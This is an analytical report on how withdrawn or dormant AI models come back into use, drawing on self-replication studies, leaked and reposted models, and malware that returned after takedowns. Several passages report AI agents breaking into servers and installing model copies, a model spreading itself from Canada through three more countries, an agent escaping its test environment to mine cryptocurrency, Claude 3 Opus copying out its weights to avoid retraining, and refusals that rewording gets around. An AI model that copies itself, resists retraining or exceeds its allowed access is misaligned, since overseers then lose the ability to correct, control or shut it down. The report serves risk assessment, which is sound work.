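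| Parameters | Bits each | Memory for the weights | Hardware that would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| 122 billion | 8 | 122 GB | Two 80 GB accelerators |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | Eight 141 GB accelerators |
| 5 trillion | 8 | 5,000 GB | Thirty-six 141 GB accelerators |

The last row is included because some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 would halve the memory needed but usually lower the model's quality somewhat.

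A model can still run on a computer that is short of fast memory, but it runs more slowly, because the computer has to read the relevant weights to produce each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for any one token, which take up 10 GB at 8 bits each. An H100, another Nvidia accelerator, can read roughly 3,000 GB a second from its memory, which would allow up to 300 tokens a second. A desktop computer's main memory might be read at 100 GB a second, which would allow up to 10 tokens a second. Reading from a fast disk at 5 GB a second would give one token every two seconds, which is tolerable for somebody who only wants to ask a few questions.

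### Electricity and money

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household socket can supply. A desktop computer with one graphics card can run from an ordinary socket. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the server's electricity costs about $1.50 an hour. Rental prices include electricity, so power mainly limits people who want to run a very large model at home.

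*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) puts the rent of one A100, an older accelerator with 80 GB of memory, at $1–2 an hour, and that of two H100s at $5–8. Running a model all month would cost about $700–1,500 on the A100 and $3,700–5,800 on the two H100s. At the H100's price per chip, the eight H200s needed for a trillion-parameter model would cost $20–32 an hour, but H200s probably cost more.

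A hobbyist could try a trillion-parameter model for an evening for about $100, but running it continuously for a month would cost at least $15,000. The cost is therefore more likely to limit how long someone runs a revived model than to stop them from reviving it.

A criminal may avoid paying for hardware by using stolen cloud accounts or hijacked servers, and an AI agent could in principle do the same. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by scientists in China with links to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Money from mining could pay for more rented computing power.

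The cost of running a model of a given ability fell quickly between 2025 and 2026, mostly because smaller models became as capable as larger ones. In a test that involved hacking a server and installing a model on it, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs on two H100s. Qwen3.6-27B, a later model with less than a quarter of the parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 on a single A100. The difference in success could be luck, but renting the hardware cost about a quarter as much. Claude Opus 4, a leading model when Anthropic released it in May 2025, had succeeded in only 2 of 36. These figures come from one kind of task, so they are at best a rough guide to the trend.

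A dormant copy gets only part of this saving. Its number of parameters doesn't change in storage, so it becomes cheaper to run only if hardware rental prices fall, the software improves or its owner rounds the weights further. A newer, smaller model will often do the same work as an old, large one for less. Over time, people should therefore revive expensive models less often, unless they want a particular one.

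### Revival by a person

A person who has the model's weights and suitable hardware can run it by installing a program, directing it to the weights file, waiting for the file to load and typing a question. This requires none of the abilities that researchers test in AI agents. Transferring the file may be the slowest step. Moving 1,000 GB takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but more than four and a half days at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home.

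The scaffold, the program that lets a model use a computer's command line, is also free. Air and colleagues ran open-weight models in two publicly available scaffolds, Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, without adapting them for hacking. Someone who can't set up the model can ask a newer AI agent to do it.

How often people revive stored models depends mostly on access and motive. Low scores on tests of AI self-replication don't show that a stolen model will stay dormant, because the thief can do any steps the AI can't.

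### Revival by an AI

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the harder case. They placed an agent on one machine, gave it the address of a second, and told it to break in and install a working model there. The second machine ran a website with a deliberate security flaw. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests.

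The closed models, Claude and GPT, couldn't copy their own weights, which stayed on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from a stored copy instead. Because one AI was starting a different AI from a file, the experiment is more useful for judging dormant copies than the word "self-replicate" suggests.

| Model and release date | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Copied the weights | Got a working model |
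|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science, called this trajectory the "genuinely new" part.

Successive Claude models improved only at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in every run, but it usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but then failed to get answers from the installed model. Opus 4.6 did both in most runs.

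These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, so it succeeded in 15% of all runs. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time in the first version of the test. Like GLM-5.3's safeguards, these refusals offer little protection, because rewording the task could get around them.

Air and colleagues found that open-weight models could copy themselves to other machines. In one trial, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland to one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. This was one successful chain, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. In a separate set of tests, copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded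 in 19%, 9% and 6% of runs at the first, second and third steps. If the steps were independent, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three without a retry.

Retries are cheap, though. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and cost $0.50 to $2 on a rented A100. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a 33% success rate means each working copy costs roughly $1.50 to $6.

The main reason not to apply these rates to the outside world is that the targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and no web application firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored the login details for the whole machine where an agent could reach them once inside. Real websites rarely expose those details. The agents also didn't have to search for targets. Few servers on the internet have suitable graphics processors, and Air and colleagues think finding one that an agent can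 also break into is probably the main obstacle.

An agent that already has access to its company's weights and servers avoids most of these obstacles, so the relevant figure is the success rate after the break-in. For Opus 4.6, that was 29 of 35, or 83%. Air and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B, a much weaker model, replicated itself 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target. Both rates are high enough that a company shouldn't count on its agents being unable to start another model.

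### Anthropic's test on small devices

Zhou and Freeman tested whether an AI could spread without any data-centre hardware. They set up an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and infected one with a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. An AI model directed the worm, which had to find the other machines, copy the necessary files to them and get a model running on each.

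GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Zhou and Freeman had made the break-in trivial by leaving each device open to connections without a login. They describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. Switching off the server would therefore have stopped the spread, but the installed copies would have remained.

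Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that it was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and that the instructions told them to spread. Most of this is right as a criticism of the headline, because GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself and an open connection doesn't test hacking ability. The complaint about instructions is weaker, because a criminal would give the same ones. The experiment is still decent evidence for the narrower claim that an AI can install a stored model on a series of machines without human help.

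Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A small model that could direct the worm might remove the need for a central server, and they think the worm would then spread with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, b in the growth-and-removal formula would be about 84 a year, so defenders who took a month to remove each instance would be much too slow.

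The scaffold made a large difference in a related test. When a 9-billion-parameter model failed to set up a device, the researchers started a fresh instance and gave it the notes left by earlier instances. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. Help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference, 华尔街见闻 reports, because the small model couldn't formulate useful questions. A revived model might therefore do considerably better if it is restored with its predecessor's notes.

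### How slow is too slow?

In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers spread a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across fifteen Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little for the whole model, so each ran two of the model's layers and passed the result on. The researchers set this up by hand. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

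At 0.39 tokens per second, a million tokens would take about 30 days, and a 300-token answer takes 13 minutes. An agent that has to write 100,000 tokens of plans, commands and corrections to finish a task would need three days. By then a login might have expired, or somebody might have fixed the flaw it was trying to use. Even in Palisade's much faster experiments, file transfers that timed out were a common cause of failure.

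Slow models can still do work that isn't urgent. A group of boxes could write about 170 scam emails a day, at 200 tokens each. More groups could write more emails, but they would do little to speed up a task in which each step depends on the one before.

华尔街见闻 compares the boxes with Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million hijacked devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. Two million devices would make about 133,000 groups of fifteen, each producing 0.39 tokens a second, for a total of about 52,000 tokens a second. A few dozen H100s, rented for perhaps $100 an hour in total, could match that. Renting would be the easier way to get that much computing power, so the attraction of a hijacked network would be that no single company could switch it off.

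The real speed would probably be lower too. The fifteen boxes shared a local network, but few homes have fifteen TV boxes, so most groups would have to send intermediate results between homes for every token. If someone unplugged a box, its group would stop until another device took over the missing layers. Zhou and Freeman showed that very cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, but at this speed the hardware would poorly suit an agent that has to react to defenders.

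### From separate skills to staying alive

Before Palisade's experiment, most tests measured replication skills one at a time. The best known is RepliBench, from UK AISI, which covers acquiring resources such as computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping the new instance running. The seven frontier models AISI first tested were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example through a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. The best-known result is from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, counting at least one success in ten attempts as a pass.

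Air and colleagues note that AISI's scores on separate tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These scores don't measure the chance of escaping, and AISI warned that a model could succeed at every component and still fail at the whole. If an agent had to complete four independent stages with a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Test designers also disagree about what counts as replication. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, includes copying a file on the same machine as well as the harder task of copying it to a neighbouring machine. Eight frontier models completed 26 of its 40 trials, or 65%. This score can't be compared with Palisade's because making a second file on the same disk adds a dormant copy but no running instance.

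In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that persistence, meaning an AI keeping itself running against its operators' wishes, existed only in laboratories. Since then, Palisade has combined breaking in, copying and installing into one process, and Anthropic has shown a simplified version on imitation household devices. Researchers prepared every target in both cases, so neither result contradicts the Safety Report.

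The incidents that companies disclosed in July involved real organisations, which had not planted flaws for the models to find. Besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, according to its statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure*. So the ease of Palisade's targets is no longer a good reason to think that agents can't break into real systems. But breaking in is only the first stage, and Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October. The Safety Report's judgment therefore seems to hold for persistence but to be too optimistic about hacking.

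AI companies have reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, made it a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release. The timing is odd given how fast the scores have risen, though the changes could be reasonable if other tests identify the same models.

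### Would an AI try?

An AI that can revive a model may not be inclined to do so. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, even as the scores went up. Other researchers have provoked such attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then took the opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Zhang and colleagues put models under operational pressure while the models controlled a group of servers, and over half of them tried to replicate.

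Apart from copying itself, an agent could have a more ordinary reason to start somebody else's dormant model, such as getting a cheap assistant that doesn't refuse requests or keeping a program working after its own session ends. In some Palisade runs, agents worked out without any suggestion that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there. Opus 4.6 did this most often. The agents had been told to install a model, so these runs don't show that they would revive one on their own initiative. But an agent with a reason to revive an open-weight model won't need to find a hidden copy.

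## AI models that returned after being withdrawn

In every well-documented case, a withdrawn AI model returned because people brought it back. Sometimes the developer restarted its own copy and could stop it again. In the other cases, someone outside the company shared a copy, and the developer could do very little about it.

| Model | Withdrawn or restricted | Back in use or circulation | Who brought it back |
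|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 24 March 2016 | 30 March 2016 | Microsoft, by mistake |
| DeepNude | Late June 2019 | By 2 July 2019 | People with copies |
| LLaMA | Restricted from 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | Someone on 4chan |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | August 2024 | By 7 September 2024 | Volunteers |
| Civitai's models of real people | May 2025 | By July 2025 | Civitai users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | By 10 August 2025 | OpenAI, after complaints |

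### Restarted by mistake

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from talking to young people on Twitter. It soon began posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day, according to Snopes (2016). It came back online six days later. Microsoft said somebody had "inadvertently activated" it during testing (quoted in ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy*). Tay got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and Fortune (2016) reported that it took over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. It stopped posting after about 15 minutes.

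The mistake was public only because the copy under test could still post to Tay's account. If Microsoft had revoked that access after the first incident, the same error would presumably still have started a looping chatbot, but its posts would not have reached the public. The incident ended quickly, as one would expect when a single company controls the model, the servers and the account. Fifteen minutes corresponds to a removal rate d of about 35,000 a year, compared with 12 in the worked example. But Tay is a poor guide to how often archived models start by accident, because engineers were working on it that week.

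### Restored because users asked

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for most users, and *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes its loss as the biggest complaint on Reddit about the launch. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They regained access that weekend, though the model was hidden among the "legacy models", according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. A few days later OpenAI put it in the main menu for all paying users.

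OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

GPT-4o was probably never dormant while it was withdrawn from ChatGPT, because other companies' software could still send requests to it through OpenAI's API. Its restoration gave people access to a model that was already running, so it is better evidence of demand than of how easily a stored model can be restarted. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that OpenAI would switch off the oldest API version on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API. If OpenAI keeps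 the weights after that without running them, they will be a dormant copy.

Some users are still campaigning, and on 7 October a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, without the training data or methods, so that it would not have to keep serving them. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o obsolete but too valuable ever to release. Publishing a model from 2024 would probably add little danger, because the free models are now much better, but the same request will be harder to grant for a popular model that is also good at hacking.

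### Copies in other people's hands

DeepNude was a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creators withdrew it after an outcry, saying that they had "greatly underestimated" the demand, according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). The program normally downloaded its weights, 2.1 GB in three files, from a server after installation. That server went offline, which should have disabled any copy that had not yet downloaded them. However, The Register (2019) reported on 2 July that copies on file-sharing networks included the weights and so worked without the server. Programmers were also taking the software apart and posting their own versions. According to Fossbytes' *DeepNude App Is Still Available On The Internet*, Vice reported that somebody was selling a copy for $20 on the chat service Discord. Nobody seems to have counted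 the copies, and the creators could do little more than disown them.

Meta was still offering LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use, when someone posted a link to the full set on the message board 4chan a week after the release. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta responded with takedown requests. Such requests can work against a website, but the 4chan link used BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to close and no central count of downloads. CyberScoop found the model easy to get from several such links, one of which somebody had asked to have added to Meta's research page on GitHub.

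Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had been openly available for about two years when its creator, Runway, took down the original page on Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people had used the model to produce child sexual abuse material, but it is less clear whether Runway removed it for that reason. Volunteers had put up a replacement page by 7 September, at most about five weeks after the removal. When aki0327, a user of Hugging Face's forum, asked why the original page gave an error, a reply directed them to the replacement, which had the same content.

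In November 2025 Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for that repost. The number of people who downloaded it is lower, because some programs download a model again every time they run. But each of those downloads probably means that somebody started the model, so the figure may be closer to the number of times the model was started than to the number of copies people kept.

All this demand was for a model that ZXC172, who also reposted it, calls "several major generational upgrades behind" in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. One reason for the demand may be the adapters people have made for the model. An adapter is a small file that changes what a larger model draws, and it generally works only with the model or model family it was trained for. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the 30 most popular adapters on the model-sharing site Civitai in January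 2025, at least 20 of which were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Anyone who wants to keep using them needs the old model. Demand for a dormant copy can therefore last for years after newer models surpass it, at least if it is cheap to run.

### The banned models of real people

Civitai also hosted adapters trained to reproduce a particular person's appearance. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 of them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a similar number labelled "celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total, an average of about 440 each. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted identifiable women.

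In May 2025 Civitai banned AI models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors and to new legislation. The site deleted at least 50,000 models. Users had anticipated the ban and begun organising an archive on Discord earlier that month, and they sped up when Civitai announced it with a short grace period. By July they had reposted more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face under uninformative names like "Test model", as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. A separate website identified them. The grace period was fair to the people who had uploaded models, but it also gave others time to copy them.

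Civitai could not remove files hosted on Hugging Face. Hugging Face removed some of the models after journalists sent it the addresses, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer's follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of the users involved still appeared to have their accounts.

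### How many removed models come back

The Civitai ban comes closest to showing how quickly withdrawn models return, because Wagner and Cetinic had a list of what the site deleted. About 5,000 of the 50,000 deleted models, or 10%, were reposted in roughly two months. If a tenth of the remaining models had been reposted every two months, 47% would have been back within a year. Reposting more likely slowed, since the archivists would have begun with the files they had saved before the deadline. A model that nobody has reposted may still be on hundreds of private disks. The deleted models had been downloaded 440 times each on average, so probably very few of the popular ones are gone.

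Two studies from 2026 found models that were still available after a host had removed them. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models whose makers advertise uses that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. They found 23,947, counting copies on different sites separately, and the sites had copied 41% of these from one another. One archive site had 8,318 such models, including 997 (12%) that Civitai had removed. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed the links that people posted on a 4chan board between January and March 2026. Nearly all the sexually explicit models led to a single archive site, which Cui and colleagues did not name. The original host had deleted 63% of the models there at least once, and all of them could still be downloaded. The 12% and 63% are shares of the models on each archive site, not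 of all the models that hosts removed.

The gap between 12% and 63% probably reflects differences between the samples, because people have more reason to post an archive link when the original page is gone. Both studies began with models that were still available and left out any that had disappeared completely, so neither figure measures the share of removed models that return.

Wang and colleagues also found signs that stricter rules lead models to move to other sites. Almost four fifths of the harmful models that the archive site gained in April 2025 arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. Civitai gained 451 harmful models that month and 446 in May, so the new rules hardly slowed the supply.

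The researchers found that few people do the archiving, which is their most encouraging result for defenders. They traced 3,820 archived files to only 424 Hugging Face accounts. They suggest that sites removing a model share its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that other sites could immediately recognise identical copies. This would stop careless reposting, but even a slight change to the file gives it a different hash.

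### Copies without their safeguards

Many circulating copies no longer refuse the requests that the developer trained the model to refuse. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 such modified models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed versions, many of which can run on home computers. These numbers are approximate because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy.

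Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. One of these accounts, which made 936 versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its files persist elsewhere. Removing the person who first modified a model achieves even less, because the repackaged versions are in other people's accounts.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 modified models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, though only 8% of the models had more than 10,000. The number of new modified models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

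Most of these models were never withdrawn, so they are not revivals. They matter here because they would still exist if the developer withdrew the original. Reviving one would also do more harm, since users would have no refusals to get past. Old copies also keep their flaws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer of an open-weight model can issue a fix but can't guarantee that anybody will adopt it.

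10a Labs also examined 1,643 GitHub applications built with the modified models. General chatbots made up 37%, a quarter were explicitly malicious, meant for uses such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest could serve either good or bad purposes. People were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and at least 140 a month by late 2025. The growth began before the supply of modified models surged, when a popular program was making them much easier to install. One family of models accounted for 30% of the applications. The revival rate therefore seems to depend more on convenience than on how many models exist, with a few convenient models getting much of the use.

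### Estimating the revival rate

Models that stay withdrawn don't make the news, so the famous cases don't show that withdrawn models usually return. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it was also retiring GPT-4.1, o4-mini and others, but it thought only GPT-4o needed a special explanation. Some models are clearly much more likely to be revived than others, and a developer can probably guess which of its models people will miss.

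For published models, the number of revivals matters more than the rate per copy, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many copies exist. If only 1% of Stable Diffusion 1.5 downloads led to somebody running it, that would still be 23,600 revivals of a model its creator had taken down.

There are almost no recorded cases of a model returning from its developer's own archive. Tay is a single accident, and estimating a yearly rate from it would require knowing how many retired models companies have kept, and for how long. The 0.1% a year used in the worked examples could be ten times too high or too low, and it would be impossible to tell from these cases.

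Most of the revivals were for ordinary use. Microsoft was testing a chatbot, GPT-4o's users liked talking to it, and many of the people who download Stable Diffusion 1.5 presumably just want to make pictures. DeepNude and the Civitai adapters are exceptions, because people wanted them back largely for their harmful uses. These examples underrepresent theft, because thieves don't post their copies in public, where researchers can count them, as hobbyists do.

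None of the cases involved a model that restarted itself or that another AI revived on its own initiative. This is weak evidence about the future, because for most of the period no AI agent could have done either.

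## How malware returns after a takedown

Police who shut down a network of infected computers usually seize the servers that control it and leave the malware on the computers. Like a dormant copy of an AI model, that malware may do harm again if someone able to use it gains access. Malware has a much longer record of such returns than AI models, and the malware's authors played no part in some of them.

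### What a takedown removes

Malware on an infected computer typically contacts a command-and-control server periodically and carries out any instructions it receives. A group of computers that one operator controls this way is called a botnet. The infected computer makes the first contact because home routers and company firewalls tend to block unexpected connections from outside. The malware finds the server using a numerical internet address or a domain name, which its authors write into the code. A domain name is more convenient because they can point it to a new server if they lose the old one, but somebody has to keep paying the registration fee.

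In a takedown, police or companies with a court order seize the servers, the domain names or both. They can also redirect the infected computers to a sinkhole, a server that receives their requests but sends back no harmful instructions. Whoever runs the sinkhole can count the addresses that connect to it, which nobody can do for dormant AI models. The malware mostly keeps running on the infected computers and sending requests for instructions. Its developers still have the source code unless police find every copy, and they keep their skills, their customers and usually some money.

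### Operators who rebuild

The takedown of Emotet in January 2021 was unusually thorough. Emotet was a botnet that its operators rented to other criminals, who used it to install their own malware. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that authorities from eight countries took control of several hundred servers and redirected the infected computers to police servers. A participant in the takedown, quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, said they had also taken all the operators' backups. In April, German police used the captured servers to send a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*.

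Emotet still returned that November, ten months after the takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Researchers at Cisco Talos noticed its return when the servers of another botnet, TrickBot, began directing infected computers to download and run a new version of Emotet. In earlier years, Emotet had installed TrickBot. In a January statement quoted by ASIS International, the US Justice Department said that the police file cut victims' computers off from the botnet but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. TrickBot may therefore have rebuilt Emotet using some computers that Emotet had infected before the takedown.

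The new Emotet botnet was smaller at first. NetSec.news reported at least 246 infected devices serving as control servers, and Talos found that the spam campaigns had not reached their old volume. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites a finding by the intelligence company AdvIntel that the operators of the Conti ransomware greatly influenced Emotet's return. These operators had been Emotet customers, so demand seems to have helped revive it, much as user demand brought back GPT-4o.

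Qakbot, another botnet that criminals used to install malware, returned less than four months after a takedown. An FBI-led operation in August 2023 freed 700,000 computers from it, according to SC Media's *New QakBot phishing campaign appears, months after FBI takedown*. Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector* reports that the US authorities also seized over $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Microsoft found a new Qakbot campaign that had begun on 11 December, but it was small and aimed only at the hospitality industry.

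The people behind Qakbot probably never stopped working. Cisco Talos' *Qakbot-affiliated actors distribute Ransom* found that they began sending out someone else's ransomware in early August and continued after the takedown. Talos concluded that the FBI had not affected the system that delivered the group's phishing emails. A defender watching only for Qakbot would have thought the threat was gone.

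The takedown of Lumma Stealer in May 2025 barely interrupted the malware, which steals passwords and sensitive files for paying customers. It had infected nearly 395,000 Windows computers in the previous two months, according to *Once-hobbled Lumma Stealer is back with lures that are hard to resist* (Goodin, 2026). The operation seized more than 2,300 domains, but Trend Micro's *Lumma Stealer Returns* describes a steady and quiet recovery. Lumma's developer said the authorities had wiped a server but could not seize it because it was in a country they had no access to. SecurityWeek, which reported the statement, also cites Trend Micro data showing hundreds of new control addresses within weeks.

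The operators also changed how they hosted their servers. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Lumma had routinely hidden its servers behind Cloudflare, a large American internet company, but after the takedown mostly used hosting companies that tolerate criminals. Lumma accounted for more than 35% of the control servers that Recorded Future detected for this type of malware in 2025, the largest share of any family, though that figure includes the months before the takedown in May. In February 2026, the security company Bitdefender reported that Lumma had recovered (Paganini, 2026, *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*).

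DanaBot began in 2018 as a program for stealing bank logins. Zscaler's *Operation Endgame 2.0* (2025) covers its takedown in May 2025. *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Zscaler found a new version in use six months later. Recorded Future saw about 10 to 30 active control servers at any one time in the second half of 2025. DanaBot was among the ten largest families of its type in 2024 but dropped out of the top ten in 2025.

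| Malware | Takedown | Time away | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | 10 months | Several hundred servers of all kinds | At least 246 control servers at first |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Under 4 months | 700,000 computers | One small campaign at first |
| Lumma | May 2025 | A few weeks | 395,000 infections in two months | Over 35% of control servers of its type in 2025 |
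| DanaBot | May 2025 | 6 months | Among the ten largest of its type in 2024 | 10–30 control servers |

The longest absence followed the operation in which police took the backups and cleaned the computers, and the shortest followed the one in which they could not reach a server. More thorough takedowns probably delayed the malware's return, although four cases can't establish this. The measures of size differ too much to compare between rows.

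As with withdrawn AI models, the well-known cases don't show how often malware returns. New malware may replace what a takedown removes. An earlier round of Operation Endgame, in May 2024, disrupted five other families, including SmokeLoader and IcedID. Recorded Future describes high turnover afterwards among programs that install other malware, with newcomers such as CastleLoader becoming more widely used. By February 2026, CastleLoader was playing a key role in spreading Lumma, Paganini reports. DanaBot had also spread Lumma before the takedowns, according to Microsoft's *Lumma Stealer* (2025). So to estimate how likely a particular program is to return, it helps to know which other programs could deliver it.

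### What arrests changed

Emotet came back even though police had arrested two people over it. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police spoke only of two citizens who had taken part in the scheme. The people able to rebuild Emotet may therefore have remained free.

Most of the decline of Meduza, another password stealer, must have come before three of its suspected developers were arrested in Russia in late October 2025. Its share of the password-stealer control panels that Recorded Future detected fell from over 40% in 2024 to about 5% in 2025. Recorded Future suggests that this fall may reflect the arrests, but if the share had stayed near 40% until late October, its average for the year would have been far above 5%.

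Trend Micro's *Lumma Stealer browser fingerprinting* reports that Lumma's activity fell markedly after somebody exposed its alleged core members later in 2025, as customers moved to its rivals Vidar and StealC. Activity was rising again by the week of 20 October. Lumma's operators seem to have cared more about being identified than about losing 2,300 domains, but not enough to give up.

An arrest can at best stop the people who run the malware, but it does nothing to the copies already on other people's computers and USB drives, as the later history of Andromeda shows.

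### Old infections under new control

Andromeda, also known as Gamarue, had been infecting computers since at least 2011, mostly to steal logins and install other malware. A takedown disrupted the botnet in December 2017, and police arrested its alleged mastermind the same year. But copies survived, and in 2021 Andromeda turned up on refurbished laptops that a UK government scheme had given to vulnerable children, according to Computer Weekly.

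SecurityWeek's *Russian Turla Cyberspies Leveraged Other Hackers’ USB-Delivered Malware* describes a case researched by the security company Mandiant. In December 2021 a USB drive infected a computer at a Ukrainian organisation with the Andromeda malware, which set itself to start at every login and began trying to contact its control servers. Some of those servers' domain names had expired, and in January 2022 someone registered one of them again. Mandiant suspects it was Turla, a hacking group linked to the Russian government.

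Turla first used the domain to learn about the infected computers. On 6 September it sent a reconnaissance program, Kopiluwak, to one victim, and two days later it added Quietcanary, which steals files. Turla appears to have taken only files created after 1 January 2021, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns. TechRadar's *Russia hacker group hijacks USB attacks by other criminals* reports that Turla had registered at least three old Andromeda domains, which put it in contact with hundreds of infections. Only one victim is known to have received Turla's own malware.

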